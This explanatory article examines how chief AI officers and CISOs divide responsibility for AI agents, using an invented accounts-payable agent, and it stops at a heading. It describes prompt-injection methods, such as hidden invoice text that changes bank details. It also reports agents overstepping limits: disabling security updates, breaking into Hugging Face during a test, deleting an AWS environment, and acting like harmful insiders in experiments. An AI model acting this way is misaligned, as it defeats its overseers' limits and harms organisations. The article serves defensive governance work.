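# How chief AI officers and chief information security officers share responsibility for AI agents

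## AI agents, prompt injection and the two offices

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction at each step. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write code, handle invoices and maintain computer systems. The chief AI officer (CAIO) leads an organisation's adoption and governance of AI, and the chief information security officer (CISO) leads the protection of its systems and data. Their work overlaps on agents because an agent may read text that a stranger wrote and then act on it with the organisation's permissions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone can put instructions in a text such as an email and get the agent to do some of what once required breaking into the organisation's systems.

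### How an agent carries out a task

An AI agent is usually built around a large language model (LLM), a system that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. The model can only produce text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists external tools, data sources, memory, planning workflows and the privileges to act among an agent's components. Five parts are enough to understand most of what happens: the model, its instructions, tools, memory and permissions.

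In an invented example, an accounts-payable agent at a mid-sized manufacturer reads 10,000 supplier emails a month, matches the invoices in them to purchase orders, and may schedule payments of up to $5,000 without human approval. Larger payments go to a clerk. The head of accounts payable is the agent's business owner, meaning the manager whose work the agent does and who is responsible for the result.

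A packaging supplier emails an invoice for $3,200, and the email starts the agent. The software around the model assembles one long text from the company's standing instructions (match each invoice to an order, compare the amounts, schedule payment if they agree), a description of the available tools, a note from memory that this supplier bills in two instalments, and finally the email. The model then produces a request to look up the purchase order. Ordinary software runs the lookup and appends the result to the text. The model processes the longer text and produces a second request, to the payment tool, to schedule a payment of $3,200 to the bank account on file. The payment system checks that the agent has permission to schedule payments and that the amount is under the limit, then accepts the request.

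The payment system enforces the $5,000 limit whatever the model writes, but nothing comparable enforces the standing instructions. They are in the same text as the invoice, and how likely the agent is to follow them depends on the model's training. The limit applies to each payment, not the total, so twenty wrong payments could cost $100,000.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model, for example through a company's customer chatbot. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. The accounts-payable agent has no public chat window, so a direct attack would have to come from an employee. But anyone who has its email address can send it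 a message. An attacker could add a sentence to an invoice telling the agent where to send the money, in lettering too pale for a clerk to notice but still readable by software.

The programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a text and instead followed a command inside it. Willison explained that this mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed and sending the combined text to the model. That same week, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

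The people attacking that bot were also its users. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first academic account of indirect prompt injection, in which the user is a victim. They showed that instructions on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer the Bing chat assistant reading the same page. They pointed out that injections could also arrive by email, and that an assistant able to both read and send mail could spread them from inbox to inbox like a computer worm. They argued that when a model retrieves outside material, processing untrusted text comes close to running a stranger's program.

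Indirect prompt injection is still harder to stop than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks in separate tests.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately, so that the database handles the text as a value whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with similarly separate inputs for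 instructions and other text, but in April 2023 he added that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), came to regard the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection as dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, explains that a database handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers have a boundary to enforce. An LLM has no such boundary because it processes all its input the same way, predicting the next token from everything so far. Developers can mark where an email begins and train the model to give less weight to commands after the mark, but both measures only reduce the chance that an injection succeeds. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete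 remedy of the kind SQL injection has.

Marking text as data is a weak defense partly because attackers can write the marks themselves. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, note that attackers include the delimiter when a system relies on one to separate data from commands. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of several models and found that the models' representation of who is speaking depends more on how a passage sounds than on how it is labeled.

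Some researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the list of numbers that represents each token by a fixed amount whenever the token comes from data. The same word then has one representation in an instruction and another in an email, from the first layer of the model onward. In small open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, this cut the average success rate of indirect attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The software must identify which text is data before the model processes it. That is easy enough for a mailbox, where everything that arrives is data. But the accounts-payable agent still has to use the invoice to decide how much to pay, and a false invoice in ordinary business language contains no command for the model to ignore.

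OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible stories. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss these attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The paper compares an agent to a customer-service clerk. Some callers will inevitably fool the clerk, so the employer caps refunds in software. The Decoder, an AI news site, called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to online scams misleading, because phishing exploits human inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a weakness in the architecture of the models. The Decoder seems right about the cause, but this makes little difference to the engineering, since either diagnosis leads to limits on what an agent can do once an attack has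 succeeded.

It is unclear how often prompt injection attacks succeed in practice. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks security risks in LLM applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if the attacks seldom worked. The practitioners also moved "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, from sixth place to third.

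David C describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only reduce the chance of a trick succeeding and the damage it does. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Suppliers are not allowed to schedule payments from the company's bank account, so the accounts-payable agent should not hold the payment tool while it reads their mail. But the agent saves the department work by both reading the mail and scheduling payments. ASD's ACSC and its partners go further than this rule and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Someone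 at the manufacturer has to choose between redesigning the agent, lowering its limit and accepting the risk, and both the CISO and the CAIO have reason to think the choice is partly theirs.

### The chief information security officer

Steve Katz became the first CISO in 1995, when the American bank Citicorp hired him after a breach that, according to ISACA's *From Humble Beginnings*, affected its electronic funds transfer system. Coury, who became a CISO herself in 2000, recounts that the thieves took more than $10 million and that the board told the chief executive to recruit someone to improve the bank's defences. Katz was working at another bank, Morgan Guaranty, when a recruiter rang. ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023) includes his recollection that he had heard only a rumour of the hack and that nobody had used the job title before.

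Firewalls, access controls, audits and incident response made up most of the work for the next quarter-century. TechTarget's *From security to trust* adds the duties that AI has brought: vetting AI vendors, setting rules for what data staff may share with AI tools, planning for AI failures and securing agents. Aaron Weismann, CISO of the American health system Main Line Health, described the core of the job more narrowly to TechTarget: "The risk my team and I own is the risk to information."

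The research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search, both of which sell services to security leaders, surveyed 662 CISOs between April and November 2025. Hildreth (2026) writes in *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* that 64% of them report to IT leaders and 36% to business leaders such as the chief executive, general counsel or chief risk officer. CISOs with more senior titles are more likely to report outside IT. In the same survey, 52% said the scope of their job was no longer fully manageable, which matters when someone has to take responsibility for a new class of software.

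### The chief AI officer

The CAIO role grew out of a business opportunity. Andrew Ng, drawing on experience with AI teams at Google, Stanford and Baidu, argued in a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article that companies with plenty of data but little knowledge of AI should hire a chief AI officer or a vice president of AI. Ng wanted someone who understood machine learning and data infrastructure and could work across departments. The role was not meant to protect companies against attackers. Speaking to executives soon afterwards, Ng compared it to that of a chief electricity officer, which made sense when electricity was new but is almost inconceivable today, as Fortune (2017) remarked.

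A CAIO typically looks for uses for AI, chooses or builds the systems, persuades departments to adopt them and sets the rules for their use. The balance between promoting and governing AI varies. US federal agencies, for example, must each name a CAIO, and in April 2025 the White House recast these officials as "change agents and AI advocates", according to a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk. In companies, the duties often existed before the title did. Nadeau's *CISA chief AI officer follow-up* describes them as spread among the chief technology officer, the chief information officer (CIO) and the CISO. It also finds no standard reporting line for the new post. Some CAIOs report to the chief executive, and others to the chief operating officer, the chief technology officer or the CIO.

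These differences in reporting lines can affect a dispute over an agent. Suppose the CAIO wants an accounts-payable agent running by spring and the CISO wants to remove its payment tool. If the CAIO reports to the chief executive and the CISO reports to the CIO, the CAIO can make the case to the chief executive directly, while the CISO has to go through the CIO.

It is hard to say how many organisations have a CAIO. IBM (2026), which sells AI systems and consulting, surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders in 33 geographies between February and April 2026, and 76% said their organisation had one, up from 26% a year earlier. Some may have counted a chief data officer whose title had been extended to include AI, rather than a full-time CAIO. The increase probably includes many such officers.

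### What each office knows

According to TechTarget, many security staff know little about how AI systems work inside, and the people who build models and products may only partly understand what security requires of them. At the manufacturer, the CAIO's staff would know why they picked the model, how its answers change with the wording of an invoice, and that a new version may behave differently even if nobody has changed the payment software. The CISO's staff would know which other systems the agent's credentials give access to, what the logs record, and how fraudsters adjust after a failed attempt.

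Experience can also mislead. David C has met many security professionals with a background in web applications who assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection. They may therefore expect to fix it, when they can only manage the risk. An AI team may instead treat an injected instruction as just another error that training can remove. The team usually measures accuracy on a sample of past invoices, which shows how the agent handles honest suppliers. That gives little idea of how the agent handles an attacker who writes an invoice to mislead the model and keeps rewriting it until a payment goes out.

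## Agent-related risk: attack, malfunction or both

Agent-related risk is the chance that an AI agent will cause harm while acting with permissions that an organisation has given it. An attacker may have steered the agent, or the model may have produced a harmful action without one. Often both an attacker and the model's own behaviour contribute, along with a permission that somebody granted too freely.

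A bug in an ordinary payment program can also send money to the wrong place, but the program repeats the error under the same conditions until someone corrects the faulty line. The accounts-payable agent has no line of code that determines which invoices it pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares agents with service accounts, the logins that companies give to programs, and finds agents worse because they choose their actions while running, from inputs their developers never saw, and can delegate work to other agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical. One successful test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a conventional program.

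A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. If a clerk asks a chatbot how much the company owes a supplier and it answers $4,800 instead of $3,200, the clerk may notice the error before paying. An agent can send the same wrong figure straight to the payment system, which will accept it because it is under the system's $5,000 limit.

### Five categories of risk

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber agencies from five countries sort the risks of agents into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

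Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. The agencies mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also count stolen identities as a privilege risk. Agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens, and a thief who copies one can act as the agent.

Design and configuration risks come from how people build an agent and connect it to other systems. In the agencies' example, a company's agent sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds another firm's scheduling component without reviewing what the component can do, and the system checks permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use that approval to reach sensitive account functions, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and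 refunds.

The behaviour category is the broadest. It covers agents that reach a goal through an unwanted shortcut, misreport what they have done or show unexpected abilities. The agencies also include prompt injection, so the category covers both malfunctions and attacks.

Structural risks come from the connections among agents. The agencies' example shows how a malfunction can turn into an attack. A small flaw causes agents for planning, retrieval and execution to keep handing each other unclear subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent output, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent selects a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

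Accountability risks arise when it is hard to find out why something happened. For example, several agents may together approve a wrong payment, with each agent's log covering only its own part. Without a full explanation, the organisation may be unable to prevent another wrong payment, even though the lack of an explanation did not cause the first.

The categories describe where a weakness lies but not who should deal with it. Structural faults, for example, may span systems that several departments run. The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, but a security analyst cannot use those frameworks to work out why a model took a shortcut.

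### The confused deputy, step by step

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts the incident behind the term "confused deputy". It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

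Hardy asks who was to blame and concludes that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when somebody added the permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own directory, and no way to keep them apart.

The agencies describe the same pattern in a procurement agent that approves purchases and corresponds with vendors. To reduce delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The tool may be unable to approve payments itself, but the agent reads its output, which the attacker can use to pass along carefully worded requests. The agent carries them out with its own privileges, modifying contracts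 and approving payments without triggering an alert.

An investigator checking the payment system's log would find an accurate entry for each payment, with the time, the amount and the procurement agent's identity. The agent did make the call, using its own credential and with permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The attacker's involvement shows only in the text that led the agent to make the call, which an ordinary payment log doesn't record.

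*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. Software would check both whenever an agent tries to use a tool, so it could distinguish a payment request that began in a stranger's email from one that began with a manager. The paper's review of 89 sources found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human, keep them within what that human had delegated, and contest them afterwards.

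The Tymshare user had an account and typed a command, but someone without an account may be able to mislead an agent through a sentence in a document it reads. Hardy wanted customers to give the compiler a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it, so that they could never pass on access they did not have. This remedy is also harder to apply to an accounts-payable agent, because the agent has to take some of its details from an invoice that comes from outside the company.

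### Where officials draw the line

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to separate malfunction from attack in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026). The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Under this definition, prompt injection is not the primary cause of a control incident, because the attacker instructed the agent.

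A control incident is one that an AI system causes, and a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a system or information. The same event can be both. The definitions are harder to apply to particular cases than they look.

### A hidden instruction redirects a payment

Suppose the manufacturer has also let its accounts-payable agent update suppliers' bank details. An email contains a hidden instruction to change the packaging supplier's account number. The agent follows the instruction, and the next payment of $3,200 goes to the attacker. Under the US definitions, this is a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident.

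The supplier will probably be the first to notice the fraud, when its payment doesn't arrive. Within the company, the CISO's office is more likely to notice than the CAIO's staff, since fraudsters were changing bank details by email long before there were agents. The CAIO's staff may see nothing unusual, because the agent read an email, called a tool with well-formed values and completed its task.

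Many agents would let the change through by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are acceptable, for instance whether the company has approved this account number.

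Mellafe Zuvic then ran a request to move a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, using a simulated merchant so no money was at stake. LangChain's default code carried it out. ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, compared the account with a list of approved ones and refused the request. In another test, an attacking model had 40 rounds to get past ScopeGate and could read the reasons for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised requests that the model produced. These are small tests by the program's own author, but the check is simple and does not depend on the model recognising an attack. It works only if the list of approved accounts comes from a source the model cannot influence, so the manufacturer's real mistake was to let the agent edit bank details.

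If only the CISO's office investigated, it would probably trace the money and block the sender, but it might never check whether another model would have been harder to fool. Mellafe Zuvic cites a comparison of 27 models in which cheaper ones, the kind companies might choose for high-volume work, attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60% of trials. Flagship models averaged 19%, although some of them also did badly. A CAIO who switched to a cheaper model could therefore make the fraud more likely without changing any security setting. If only the CAIO's office investigated, it might add the email to its tests and rewrite the agent's instructions without checking whether the attacker had written to other departments.

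### An uptime agent turns off security updates

As an example of a malfunction, the agencies describe an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because installing them requires a reboot. This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. No attacker is involved, but the event fits the US definition of a control incident if the organisation's update policy was one of the limits on the agent, even an unstated one. It is probably also a cybersecurity incident, since the definition of that term includes violations of security policy.

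The CAIO's staff have little reason to look into an agent whose uptime figures are excellent. The CISO's office is more likely to find the problem, when a scan finds servers that have missed a month of updates, and may well start by looking for an intruder. The simplest way to prevent this would have been to deny the agent permission to change update settings. Testers could also have looked for such shortcuts, as the agencies recommend, and written security requirements into the goal.

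A security team working alone might turn the updates back on but leave the agent's goal unchanged, and the agent might then find a way to postpone the reboots. If the AI team handled the problem alone, it might correct the goal but forget that anyone could have broken in through the servers during the month they were unpatched.

The uptime agent is hypothetical, but models under test have gone much further without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype were given a benchmark of hacking ability, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The same incident was a test that exceeded its limits for OpenAI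 and a break-in for Hugging Face.

An agent can also cause trouble without breaking through any security controls. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade a project maintainer to approve a contribution. The test environment worked as its designers intended, but it left the agents able to do more than they were supposed to do. Rates from hacking tests are a poor guide to how often an invoice agent would misbehave, but the uptime agent was able to switch off updates because it, too, had more access than its purpose required.

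### An update agent deletes the firewall logs

An organisation gives its software-patching agent broad permission to write to company devices. A user asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the user is outside the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs directly.

This case is closer to Hardy's story than the redirected payment is, because the request comes from a genuine user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls such cases "confused deputy" and gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries.

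In the agencies' version, the user is a malicious insider, so an adversary directed the action and it falls outside the US definition of a control incident. But an employee might make the same request in good faith, perhaps to free some disk space. The definition mentions operators and adversaries, and this employee is not clearly either. The agent would take the same actions in both versions, and on the day of the incident nobody would know whether the user was malicious.

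The CISO's office should notice the missing logs if it keeps copies elsewhere or has an alert for gaps. The CAIO's staff would probably count the task as a success, because the agent installed the patch and did everything else the user asked. To prevent the deletion, the organisation could have had the agent's software check each request against the user's permissions. The agencies also recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it.

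A security team investigating this alone might find the insider and protect the firewall logs, but miss that the model will carry out any extra task someone attaches to a legitimate request. An AI team might train the agent to refuse such requests, but not investigate what the insider wanted to hide.

### Identity, permissions and an owner

Narrower permissions would have prevented the harm in all three cases, whether or not there was an attacker. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs, and it is hard to apply to an agent that has no identity of its own.

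Suppose the manufacturer saves time by letting the accounts-payable agent log in as one of the clerks. The agent can now approve the larger payments that a clerk is supposed to approve, and the log will record those approvals under the clerk's name. If the agent starts misbehaving, IT cannot cut it off without locking out the clerk. When the clerk leaves, IT has to choose between stopping the agent's invoice processing and keeping a former employee's account open.

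*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead. Under delegation, the agent presents a digital token that identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that permissions should shrink whenever one agent passes authority to another. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a token should also name the task, the permitted tools, the places the agent may send data, a budget and an expiry time. At the manufacturer, a budget would cap the agent's total payments.

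An interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 shows what can happen when an agent works with an employee's access. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed engineers' decision to let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro reportedly determined that it needed to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, said the event affected one service in one region, and argued that the same could have happened with any developer tool. It also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected". According to The Decoder, the tools reportedly had a human operator's permissions, with no mandatory peer review. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to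 its production systems.

The incident could involve problems of both access control and AI autonomy, although Amazon presented these as alternatives. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and the model selected that action if the newspaper's sources are right. Amazon's fix makes sense in either case. An AI team would still want to know why the model selected deletion, because next time the engineer might have only the permissions the job requires.

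It can be difficult to say what an agent's job requires. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. After reading the comments, NIST wrote in August 2026 that many of the problems with agent identity have troubled identity management for decades. That seems right about borrowed accounts, but the question about unpredictable actions is newer. The accounts-payable agent has a narrow job and a short list of tools, but a general office assistant may need the calendar one day and the contract files the next. A company that grants the assistant access to everything it might need is no longer applying least privilege.

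Somebody therefore has to keep reviewing what each agent can do. The agencies recommend that organisations keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent not in it. Each entry should name the agent's business owner. At the manufacturer, the head of accounts payable can say whether the agent still needs to edit bank details, which neither the CISO nor the CAIO is likely to know.

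### How far agents resemble insiders

Even a clearly identified agent with sensible permissions can do damage within them. SC Media's commentary *The next insider threat doesn't have a pulse* criticises the security industry for treating verified identities as the answer, when "a perfectly credentialed agent can still behave badly". The same is true of employees, and many security writers now compare agents with insiders.

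Anthropic compared AI models to harmful insiders in a 2025 post on "agentic misalignment", which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. In its experiments, models from every major provider it tested behaved like harmful insiders in at least some cases when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

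Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) take the comparison with insiders furthest in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, which calls the risk from AI models in government agencies and their contractors "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. US definitions of insider risk require authorised access and harm, which can be unwitting, so an agent can qualify without malice. Yet most of the official rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes based on them may leave agents out. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously and add controls that hold even when testing and monitoring fail. They acknowledge that bad behaviour in contrived experiments does not show that models will behave the same way in use.

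According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the comparison helps with failures that have no outside attacker, which classifications of attacks tend to put in the wrong category. The survey also claims that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", but this is true only because it defines such an agent as one that behaves correctly until deployment. A real agent with a distorted goal might well misbehave in a test, particularly if the testers vary the conditions.

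The comparison between agents and human insiders is weakest on motive. Insider programmes look for grievances, debts and outside loyalties, and they deter people with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, none of which applies to an agent. *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026), published by WorkOS, which sells identity software, cites a Google DeepMind review of a million agent runs in which most incidents came from overeagerness. ISACA points out that security programmes also expect people to keep fairly regular hours and stay within known roles, whereas agents run continuously. An alert for logins at three in the morning is therefore no use for monitoring an agent that works all night.

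Bribing a clerk compromises only that clerk, but a company may run the same model in dozens of agents, and an email that misleads one may mislead the others. An agent may also follow an attacker's instruction while processing one email and then handle the next invoice correctly, so its general record is weak evidence about any particular payment.

An investigator can ask an employee what happened and compare the answer with other evidence. An agent will also answer, but its answer is more generated text and may have little to do with what caused the action. Running the model again many times on the same inputs and counting how often it does the same thing is usually more informative. The people who know how to do that mostly work for the CAIO, while the CISO usually has the logs they need.

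## Accountability: who answers for an agent

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, which means explaining it and taking the consequences. People in companies often confuse it with other duties when they say that someone "owns" an agent or its risks. They might mean that the person built the agent, approved it, or has to face the board after a payment goes missing. A CAIO and a CISO can both sincerely say that they own agent risk, then discover after an incident that each expected the other to answer for it.

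### Doing the work, deciding, advising and answering

Suppose an engineer on the CAIO's staff writes the standing instructions for the manufacturer's accounts-payable agent and adjusts them whenever the model changes. The engineer is responsible for this work and has to fix any mistakes in the instructions, but the board won't ask an engineer why the company lets software pay its suppliers.

Authority to decide includes the power to approve the manufacturer's agent, raise its $5,000 limit or switch it off. Different people can hold these powers. It would make sense to let only one executive start the agent but let any night-shift security analyst stop it.

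A right to be consulted is weaker than authority. If the company has to consult its lawyer about the agent, the project must wait for the lawyer's opinion but can go ahead against it. Someone with a veto, by contrast, can stop the project. If the CISO believes the security office has a veto and the CAIO believes it only has a right to be consulted, they may not discover the disagreement until the week of the launch.

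The accountable person answers for the result, whoever did the work or gave advice. Many companies record these roles in a RACI chart, which sets out who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The chart has no separate letter for authority, so a company can fill one in correctly and still make someone accountable for an agent they have no power to switch off.

The consultancy Deloitte recommends a more detailed record that names a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use of AI. The record would also show who can approve deployment, who can pause or restrict the system, and whom to consult or inform. Deloitte also wants a single owner accountable for the outcome, without whom naming three owners could easily bring back the confusion over who answers for the agent. Listing separately who can pause the system is probably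 the most useful part, because an agent that is sending wrong payments will keep sending them while people look for whoever approved it.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose the chief executive asks whose fault it was that a hidden instruction redirected the supplier's $3,200 payment. The head of accounts payable had wanted the agent to update bank details because clerks were spending hours on it. An IT administrator had granted the permission because the request came from a manager authorized to make it. The CAIO's staff had picked a cheap model that turned out to be easy to mislead. The CISO's staff had checked how the agent logged in, but not which account numbers it could send to the payment system. All of them did something fairly ordinary, and the money would probably have reached the supplier if any one of them had acted differently.

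Political philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where many people contribute to a harm but none of them can fairly be held responsible for all of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He was dissatisfied with blaming only the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, and with blaming the organisation as a whole, which tends to leave no individual responsible. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

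At the manufacturer, this approach would produce a fair list of small faults after a long investigation, but nobody would answer for the payment as a whole. A company can address this beforehand by appointing someone who agrees to answer for whatever the agent does, including the results of other people's mistakes. In return, the appointee gets the power to limit or stop the agent, without which they would just be a convenient person to blame. The appointment doesn't make them morally to blame for everything that goes wrong, but it gives them a reason to ask, before any money is missing, whether the agent should be editing bank details at all.

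Agents make accountability harder to assign, partly because they depend on outside companies for models and tools. In a Deloitte survey, 63% of technology leaders said their reliance on vendors had grown over the past year. The agent also selects the action, but a company cannot discipline software or ask it to make amends.

### How often each executive is accountable

In 2026, the research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search added questions about AI to their benchmark of security departments. The benchmark draws on more than 1,400 CISOs and security staff. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only CISOs, 514 of them, answered the AI questions. The table shows how many said the CISO or the CIO had primary accountability for AI governance.

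| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | CIO accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

In the largest companies, the most common answer was a CAIO or head of AI, at 22%. Hinton reports that 15% to 19% of companies, depending on size, have no single accountable executive. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives 14% to 19% for the same benchmark.

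The figures for the largest companies are based on only 73 of them. The CAIO's 22% is about 16 companies and the CIO's 18% is about 13, so a couple of different answers could have reversed their order. The CISO's 7% is about five companies, so the gap between the CISO and the CAIO is more convincing. It is also fairly clear that the CISO's share falls from small companies to large ones. One likely reason is that a small company has no CAIO, so it gives the job to an executive it already has.

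These percentages are only indirect evidence about agents. AI governance includes matters such as bias and copyright, and a company could make its CAIO accountable for all of that while still expecting the CISO to explain a payment that an attacker redirected. The benchmark also does not include CAIOs' answers about the same companies.

Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that 96% of the 650 CISOs surveyed are "responsible for AI governance and risk management" and calls them "the de facto AI policy leaders" of their organisations.

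The wording probably explains most of the difference. Only one executive can have primary accountability, but any number can be responsible for something, so both surveys could be right about the same company. A CISO on a committee that vets AI tools could reasonably claim responsibility for AI governance, and so could a lawyer on the same committee. Splunk describes CISOs taking part in such committees and sharing accountability with other executives. It does not print the question that the CISOs answered, so it is hard to tell how much responsibility a "yes" implied.

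The samples also differ. Oxford Economics carried out the survey for Splunk in nine countries in July and August 2025, before some respondents answered the IANS and Artico benchmark, and the 96% is not broken down by company size. Still, a different mix of companies could hardly explain the gap between 26% and 96%. Splunk sells security software to CISOs and would benefit if they had wider duties and bigger budgets. That interest may have influenced the leap from saying CISOs share a duty to calling them "policy leaders" more than it influenced the count. IANS and Artico also have customers among CISOs, and Artico earns fees by filling executive posts.

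A company may have decided who governs AI but not who runs its defences. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 500 security professionals, in which 73% of organisations reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. HiddenLayer sells such controls, and "conflict" could mean anything from a brief disagreement to a lasting dispute. The figure suggests that disagreement is common but does not show that it does much harm.

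### The case for the CISO

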